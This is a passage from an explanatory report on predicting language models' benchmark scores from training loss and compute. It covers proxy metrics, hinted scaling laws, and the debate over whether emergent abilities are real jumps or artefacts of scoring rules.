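The assumption works well for models trained on the same data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from a single corpus. Some models saw each document once, some saw the same documents many times, and others also read paraphrases written by another model. All the models fell on one curve relating loss on held-out text to average accuracy on five benchmarks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have equal ability when they have equal loss,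 even if they differ in size, architecture and tokenizer.

Qin and colleagues conclude that loss predicts ability regardless of the training set-up, but all their training text, including the paraphrases, came from the same corpus. Ge, Xing and colleagues trained two series of models with the same architecture and sources of text, but with different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH. They also found that published models from several developers scored differently on MMLU and BBH at the same loss per character.

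An average loss can hide differences in what models predict well, because it gives every token equal weight. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting mathematics and the other is better at predicting news articles. For the same reason, how models compare depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on a reading-comprehension benchmark. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on program code.

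Researchers have tried to recover the information that averaging the loss discards. Ge, Xing and colleagues learned a weight for each token, so that the tokens most relevant to a benchmark count most. Their predictions had a mean squared error of around 0.001 (a typical error of about 3 points). *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors on 14 benchmarks when predicting scores from many separate losses, but an accurate fit needed more than 200 sets of validation text.

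In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) test models on worked solutions to the tasks instead of general text. They run a model over a solution written by an expert (in their experiments, a stronger AI model). At each token they record, for example, whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely and how uncertain the model was. They then combine these records into 80 *proxy metrics* by weighting the tokens in different ways. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the right steps, so the metrics can show ability before the task score rises.

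The researchers then used actual scores on some benchmarks to learn how to combine the metrics, and used the combination to predict how 18 models would rank on held-back benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general web text.

Patel and colleagues also forecast the final scores of one 7-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks, using only the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with the loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and their average error was lower mostly because they avoided very large errors. Their worst error was 6.9 points, while the loss and compute were each off by about 13 points on at least one benchmark. All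 the forecasts are for a single training run, so they don't show that proxy metrics from small models can predict the scores of a much larger one.

### Where the method goes wrong

The most serious failures occur when all the available models are still on the flat part of the curve. In the running example, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP has a loss of 1.991 and gets about one question in 5,000 right. On a benchmark of ordinary size, it and every smaller model would almost certainly score zero. Curves with almost any midpoint and steepness would fit those scores.

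van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show this with Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP. The largest solves 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and most of the others solve almost none. When the researchers fitted both steps to the smaller models, the method forecast almost no improvement and missed by 16 to 24 points. The error can also go the other way. For another family of models, Qwen2.5, an S-curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest predicted nearly 100% for the largest, which actually scored 12%.

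Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the shape of the curve in the Delphi test, but the forecasts were still poor. The largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the score. In the running example, an error of 0.01 nats near the midpoint changes the score by about 12 points. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.043 nats in that example and raises the score from 24% to 73%. Under Epoch AI's constants, the loss would fall by 0.032 nats and the score would rise to only 61%. A developer training the world's most capable model also has no stronger models to add.

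van Adrichem and colleagues' own solution is to make the benchmark easier by controlled amounts. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fit one S-curve to all the results, adding the amount of help to the logarithm of compute inside the logistic function, so that a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

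Using only Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, this method forecast the score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. However, the method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, and the most accurate version also needs a suitable stronger model. It is also sensitive to random variation between training runs. On Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs for most amounts of compute, but 10.2 points when they used only one.

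The ceiling is also uncertain, because small models give little information about it. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and a perfect score to keep the fit stable when the real data were noisy. This in effect assumes a ceiling of 100%, which is too high if some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. Gundlach and colleagues' MMLU curve levels off at 80%. In the running example, S-curves with ceilings of 100% and 80% can both pass exactly through the scores of the two smallest models. For the 10^26 model, the curve with the 100% ceiling then gives a score of 73%, and the other gives 64%. For the 10^27 model, they give 92% and 76%.

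Some tasks do not follow an S-curve. A logistic curve can only rise as the loss falls, but researchers have found tasks on which larger models do worse, and others with U-shaped scaling, where medium-sized models do worse than both smaller and larger ones. This can happen if a model first learns an easy but wrong pattern and only later learns when to ignore it. Adding more small models to the fit would not help predict the later improvement, since their scores would only show the decline.

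Scores also fluctuate during training, even when the long-term trend is upward. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest model's scores repeatedly rose and fell between checkpoints in eight of nine task categories, and answers to many individual questions switched back and forth between right and wrong. Over the last fifth of its training, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions and 0.6 points on the average across categories. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

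A difference of two or three points between a forecast and one checkpoint may therefore mean very little. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints made the scores somewhat steadier in these experiments. Fluctuations in a small model can also help identify bad forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues found that forecast scores tended to have larger errors on benchmarks where a small model's task loss varied more over its last ten checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.82.

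### A projection from 2023

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a fitted curve to estimate how spending more on training would affect performance. The curve was a power law that OpenAI had published, relating training compute to its models' success on a set of programming problems. Lohn converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and converted OpenAI's measure into the chance that a program would work.

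| Training cost | Projected pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

On these figures, raising the budget ten-thousandfold from GPT-4's level would add only about 17 points. But Lohn pointed out that the record was already 94.4% because developers had adapted GPT-4 for programming, and he concluded that ingenuity could achieve more than spending. He also allowed that a small improvement might unlock a valuable ability.

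The tests have since become harder. The software benchmarks in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* are SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and Vibe Code Bench. SWE-bench asks models to fix real problems in existing software, and AI Accelerator Institute's *8 stats that show AI got smarter faster than it got safer* puts scores near 100%. The comparison is indirect, but models that can do this would very probably beat 91% on Lohn's simpler problems, and no developer has spent close to a trillion dollars on a training run. The projection was far too low as a guide to what models would soon be able to do. However, it was meant to isolate the effect of spending, and later scores can't test that because algorithms and training methods also improved.

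The choice of test also made the returns to spending look small. GPT-4 already solved about three quarters of the problems, much like the 10^26 model in the running example, so even a perfect successor could have gained only 26 points. On a test where GPT-4 solved almost none of the problems, the same increase in spending might have produced a much larger gain.

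## Checking whether a sudden jump comes from the scoring rule

When every small model scores near zero on a task and a larger one does well, the larger model may have learned something the others lacked. Or performance may have improved steadily with model size, but the scoring rule gave no credit for partial progress. In that case, a different measure might have shown improvement among the smaller models.

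### The claim of 2022

Jumps of this kind became a central topic after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published their survey *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores on tasks that require such an ability stay close to chance until some threshold, then rise well above chance. They concluded that no one could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

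The examples came from several families of models. For each ability, the table gives the smallest model in the family that did clearly better than chance.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
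| Answering MMLU's exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Comparing word meanings (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

In the Word in Context benchmark, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, later did better than guessing without that change, so GPT-3's failure was not due to a limit of the design.

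The thresholds vary between model families, though. A smaller version of PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's earlier LaMDA scored near chance, despite using less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this.

They also found signs of progress below the thresholds. They measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The loss fell as the models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the scores jumped. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together at first, and scores rose when the two separated. The small models' losses did not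 indicate where the jump would come.

### How exact match can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is ℓ. Its probability of producing the right token is then

p = e^(−ℓ)

Exact match gives credit only if every token is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is

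p × p × … × p = p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

The table shows what happens as p rises.

| Probability of each right token (p) | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 20 | Expected wrong tokens, L = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |

For the 20-token answer, raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 adds about one point to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 24 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. On a 100-question test, a model with p = 0.7 would score zero 92% of the time and a model with p = 0.8 would score zero 31% of the time, so both could easily appear unable to do the task.

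Independence between token errors is only an approximation, as the paper acknowledges. If a model gets every token right in nine answers out of ten and every token wrong in the tenth, p is 0.9 and exact match is 90% at any answer length. When errors cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than p^L and depends less on length.

The formula also limits how sudden a jump can be. Suppose the loss on the answer's tokens has no floor and falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does in the running example. Raising exact match from 1% to 50% would then take about 200,000 times as much compute. This holds for any answer length, because a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models without making it steeper against the logarithm of compute. But GPT-3's score on three-digit arithmetic rose from close to zero to well above it when compute roughly doubled.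 Its loss on those answers must have fallen much faster than its loss on ordinary text, so exact match alone can't explain why the jump was so steep. This is still consistent with the argument, which assumes only that the loss on the answers falls smoothly.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores jumped as the models got larger when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by *edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to get the correct answer. Performance on this measure improved gradually with model size.

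They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. These results are good evidence that the small models had some ability that a test with fewer questions didn't detect. They are weaker evidence that progress was smooth, because four models leave large gaps in the curve.

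The second test used BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each combination of task, scoring rule and model family a score that is high when most of the improvement comes in a single step between model sizes. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five showed possible jumps. Two rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 survey, had compiled by hand. They were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. That share would be weaker evidence that scoring rules produce the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway.

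The researchers then rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, using the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also warned that some reported jumps could be flukes, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families give roughly 90,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance.

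The 2022 survey had already judged exact match to be at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jump on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option and errors can't compound over a long answer. The later paper replies that multiple-choice grade also has a threshold. If the right option's probability rises from 30% to 36% while the most likely wrong option stays at 33%, the score for that question changes from zero to one. This explains a jump on one question, but a whole benchmark jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

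Wei and colleagues had also tried scoring rules that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts short runs of words an answer shares with a reference answer. On three tasks with written answers, the scores still jumped at the same point. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth measure. BLEU is zero if an answer contains no run of four words from the reference, even if many single words match. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small rise in the error rate per token caused a sharp fall in BLEU.

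The third test produced jumps on purpose in image models, where researchers had not reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff made the share of reconstructed images jump. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually, but requiring every character in a short sequence to be right produced a jump.

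These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The paper says that some emergent abilities may be real. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer.

### Explaining a jump afterwards and predicting it beforehand

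Jason Wei replied to the critics in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps disappear under a smoother measure, but thought this mattered mainly if the smoother measure could be used to predict the jump, and he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team had found that the loss improved before scores did, but could not use the loss to predict when scores would rise.

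To predict the jump, a forecaster needs a smooth measure to extrapolate and a way to convert it into the score. Suppose the measure is per-token accuracy, p. If every answer had 20 tokens and errors were independent, the exact-match score would be p^20, and the forecaster could calculate it by extending the trend in p. But if errors cluster to an unknown degree, a p of 0.9 could mean an exact-match score anywhere from 12% to 90%. Small models that almost never get a whole answer right give little information about where in that range the score will fall.

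Later work has partly answered this objection. When Meta forecast Llama 3's performance, it converted a loss into a score fairly accurately, but it did not rely on small models alone. Methods that need only small models are newer and cover only some kinds of task.

Wei also answered the objection that jumps come from plotting compute or model size on a logarithmic axis. He wrote that GPT-3's arithmetic score still rises abruptly on a linear axis, between about 7 and 13 billion parameters. Another objection is that scores would look smooth if enough model sizes were tested. Wei replied that the curve would still be flat before it rose, so extrapolating the flat part would miss the rise.

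### When only a complete answer is useful

Wei's other main reply was that exact match is often the measure people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a related argument in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compared a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks also require several things to go right together, and one mistake in a chain of reasoning can ruin the rest, so Barak didn't conclude that all such jumps are illusions.

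He also pointed out that people may not know how to divide a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. So even if performance on every part improves smoothly, a forecaster might precisely predict the loss of a model with ten times the compute, as in the running example, without knowing which new tasks it could do.

Whether the all-or-nothing score is right for estimating economic value depends largely on how much it costs to fix mistakes. Suppose a correct 20-token computer command is worth $1, and a command with any error is worth nothing. The first column of values below is calculated from p^20. The second shows the value if a person fixes each wrong token for 10 cents.

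| Probability of each right token | Value of 1,000 commands without repairs | Value of 1,000 commands after paying for repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | $0.80 | $400 |
| 0.80 | $12 | $600 |
| 0.90 | $122 | $800 |
| 0.95 | $358 | $900 |

Without repairs, nearly all the value comes from the last two models. With cheap repairs, even the weakest model is useful, and each percentage point added to p is worth $20. The second column leaves out the cost of finding the mistakes, which can be large if someone has to check every command. So value can still jump even when a smoother score shows no jump, especially when nobody can check the work cheaply.

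Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the best measure depends on what people want. They knew of no studies measuring whether human judgments of a model's answers have such thresholds.

### Checks on a reported jump

A forecaster can start by rescoring the answers with a smoother measure. For written answers, this could be edit distance or the loss on the correct answer. Neither requires training another model. A gradual curve would show that the small models were making progress.

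Multiple-choice tests need more care because the score also depends on the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined this effect in five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer correlated with training compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options correlated that strongly for only about 40%. Converting that share into a right-or-wrong score weakened the correlation further.

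Scores on multiple-choice tests can be hard to predict because a larger model may give more probability to the right answer and even more to a tempting wrong one. The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it didn't solve this problem, so a measure can be smooth and still be hard to predict. For these tests, tracking the probabilities of the right and wrong options separately is better.

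The smooth measure may also fail to track the ability being tested. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that each solved between 1.7% and 3.0% of a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, and ranked them by their loss on worked solutions. This ranking had almost no relation to the models' actual ranking (a rank correlation of −0.05). On competition mathematics, the correlation was 0.33.

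*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends further checks, such as separating questions by difficulty, rewording the prompt and removing its worked examples. If the jump moves or disappears, it depends on the test conditions as well as the model.

#### More questions and more attempts

The lowest score above zero on a 100-question test is 1%. On a 1,000-question test, the model in the earlier table that gets 1.2% of its 20-token answers right would average about 12 correct answers and almost never score zero.

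When there are no more questions to add, the forecaster can let the models try each one many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers until one or two were correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. They found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models, and the rates improved consistently with model size.

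They then fitted success rates with the formula

success rate = e^(−c · N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. The formula is the exact-match formula from above, with a loss that falls as a power of model size. The researchers fitted models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Fitting each question separately gave a forecast of 5.987% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the actual score was 5.990%. Other forecasts were less accurate, such as 0.31% against an actual score of 0.26% on a task that involves naming films from emoji. The larger model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest fitted model, so this is a much shorter extrapolation than the running example requires.

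Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when success is very rare, and it works poorly on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses make small improvements hard to detect. It also doesn't make every task predictable. On at least five of eight further tasks, success accelerated in a way the formula could not fit.

#### More model sizes and more training runs

A jump between two neighbouring models may look sudden only because no intermediate sizes were tested. GPT-3's second-largest version used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP and its largest used 3.1 × 10^23, nearly 14 times as much. Its results on four- and five-digit arithmetic are therefore consistent with either a sharp threshold or a gradual rise across that range. The three-digit result is stronger evidence of a steep rise, because the jump occurs between two models whose compute differed by a factor of two. Training intermediate sizes or testing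 checkpoints from the larger model's training run would help show how steep each rise is.

Training only one model at each size can also mislead. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one for those that had not. With one seed per size, some series showed a sudden jump and others a steady rise. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

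They found a similar split on MMLU after randomly resetting part of a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters and retraining it 80 times. Some versions scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not create it. It is unclear whether full training runs of the largest models vary as much. If they do, a forecaster should estimate both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

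#### Predicting the jump from smaller models

The most demanding check is to set aside every model that has already made the jump and try to predict it from the rest. If this works, the forecaster can use the same method on a task that no model can yet do. Snell and colleagues did this with *finetuning*, which means training a model further on examples of a particular task. Finetuned models start to succeed at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning data moves the jump further towards weak models. The researchers fitted

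E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave a forecast for the model without finetuning.

On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the loss at which scores began to rise, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked with models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. That fourfold gap gives useful warning, but it is smaller than the tenfold step in the running example. An error of 0.1 nats would also be too large in that example, where even a hundredfold increase from 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.073 nats. By comparison, the hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave their models worked across a thousandfold gap in compute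 on GSM8K.

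## Checking for thresholds that remain under a smooth measure

Some jumps remain under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known examples. It compares models by their loss instead of their size or training compute.

They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese. All the models used the same mix of text, tokenizer and basic design. On each benchmark, models with equal loss scored about equally well, whatever their size.

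On eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, which stayed close to chance on all four.

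Rescoring MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct answer did not remove the bend at a loss of 2.2. The Brier score is harder to interpret because it began to improve before the threshold. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where zero is perfect. A model that puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02. A model that shifts from uneven guesses like these to equal probabilities improves its Brier score without getting better at finding the right answer. The measured Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below 2.2. A gradual improvement in this score, like the one that made LaMDA's jumps disappear, is therefore not always progress on the task.

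Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With scores rescaled so that chance is zero, they write

S(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss L falls. This describes a change in slope rather than a jump, since a model whose loss is just below η may be barely better than chance.

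Putting the scaling law into this definition gives the compute at which the ability appears:

C = (K / (η − E))^(1/κ)

If the threshold in the running example were 1.82 nats, the ability would appear at 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 1.83 nats it would appear at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 1.81 nats it would appear at 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so an uncertainty of 0.01 nats either way produces a threefold range in compute.

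The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. Even on the same text, equal loss does not guarantee equal ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque. One version saw only Basque, and the other also saw 20% English. The two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well, but the version with English jumped by eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version made no such jump, and it had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Du's team held the training text fixed, so this result limits how far their finding applies but does not contradict their measurements.

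### How many small jumps make a smooth loss curve

If abilities appear at thresholds, it may seem odd that the loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation that needs three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A model either has a given skill or lacks it.
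2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law.

In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. The share of tokens that need the k-th most common skill is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α sets how quickly the frequencies drop, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. Suppose the average loss on a skill's tokens is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has a loss of a on the tokens they cover and b on the rest. Replacing the sum over the missing skills with an integral gives

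L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

This is a power law above a constant floor, a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to model size and α is the scaling law's exponent for model size.

For example, take α = 1, b = 3 nats and a = 1 nat. The most common skill then covers 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the third 7%.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens covered | Loss | Fall from the row above |
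| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 3.000 | |
| 1 | 60.8% | 1.784 | 1.216 |
| 10 | 94.2% | 1.116 | 0.668 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.012 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 99.94% | 1.001 | 0.011 |

Once a model has learned ten skills, each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the reducible loss to about a tenth. The model learns every skill in a single jump, but the later jumps are far too small to see in the total loss.

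The last row matters most for the value of scaling. Going from 100 to 1,000 skills lowers the loss by only 0.011 nats. The loss weights each skill by how often it comes up in text, but a customer may give a rare skill far more weight. In the running example, the best model for ten times the compute is 2.9 times as large under Hoffmann's formula. If model size is what limits the number of skills, the larger model has 2.9 times as many, while the reducible loss falls by 30%. The theory covers only the number of skills, so a forecaster can't use it to determine whether the new ones are worth anything.

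Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Each puzzle used a different set of three digits, and their frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and its average loss fell as a smooth power law.

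The results were less clear-cut for real language. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several skills at once. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any smooth curve could be the sum of improvements from enough small skills.

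The theory makes one testable prediction: if the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). Hoffmann's α of 0.339 would give 0.253, but the measured value was 0.285. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that, across published scaling laws, the theory can predict the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps, an error in the same direction. Many discrete skills can therefore produce a smooth loss curve, but this account of how models learn them is only roughly right.

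### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A skill that appears suddenly may appear in some training runs and not in others. Zhao and colleagues found that when small models were trained to add long numbers, results at a given model size formed one cluster of successes and one of failures. The two clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure that, like exact match, depends on the worst token.

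They also found a real minimum size. Models with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or when each layer had two *attention heads* (the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens). The most common result among runs of the same size jumped only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one model at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

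More training data on a task had much the same effect as a larger model. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text used to retrain the partly reset Qwen2.5 models, most of the 80 runs with the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. The training losses formed one smooth cluster, so a developer watching the loss would probably not have noticed that some runs had failed.

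Larger models are not always more consistent. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they always applied the word-order rule.

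### Attention patterns as a cause of sudden learning

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the change inside a model that causes a jump. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

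All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this task, but some runs with smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so the scoring rule did not create the jump. But for most of training the checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise could still have been gradual between them.

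The jump coincided with a change in *attention patterns*, the weights that each attention head gives to earlier tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight roughly evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy, and the model needed both to continue the sequence.

To test whether these patterns caused the new ability, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the last checkpoint before the jump, but replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, a technique called *patching*. Most of the new ability appeared immediately, although none of the older model's parameters had changed. The rest of the network could already do its part of the task, but the older model wasn't attending to the right parts of the prompt. They got similar results on three other tasks, including identifying who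 receives something in a sentence.

Patching is strong evidence about the cause, but it can't be used to forecast the ability, because the patterns come from a checkpoint that already has it. The researchers could go further with artificial tasks because they knew the right pattern in advance. In one task, a model had to predict the next state of each cell in a row from that cell and its neighbours. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but it learned almost immediately when the researchers nudged its attention towards the right cells. The plateau before learning lasted longer with longer inputs, even though the rule was no harder.

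These models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the language tasks were elementary. The results explain how a threshold can arise for a simple skill such as copying, but it is still unknown whether the same mechanism limits harder abilities, such as fixing a large program.

Hong and Hong (2025) found that very small models can also change abruptly, in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise quickly, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. Neither change was visible in the loss curve.

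This is weak evidence for a threshold inside the model, because two of Hong and Hong's choices could each make gradual learning look abrupt. They gave no partial credit, counting a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text. By default, they also took the model's most likely character at each step, so a tiny change in probabilities could change a whole word.

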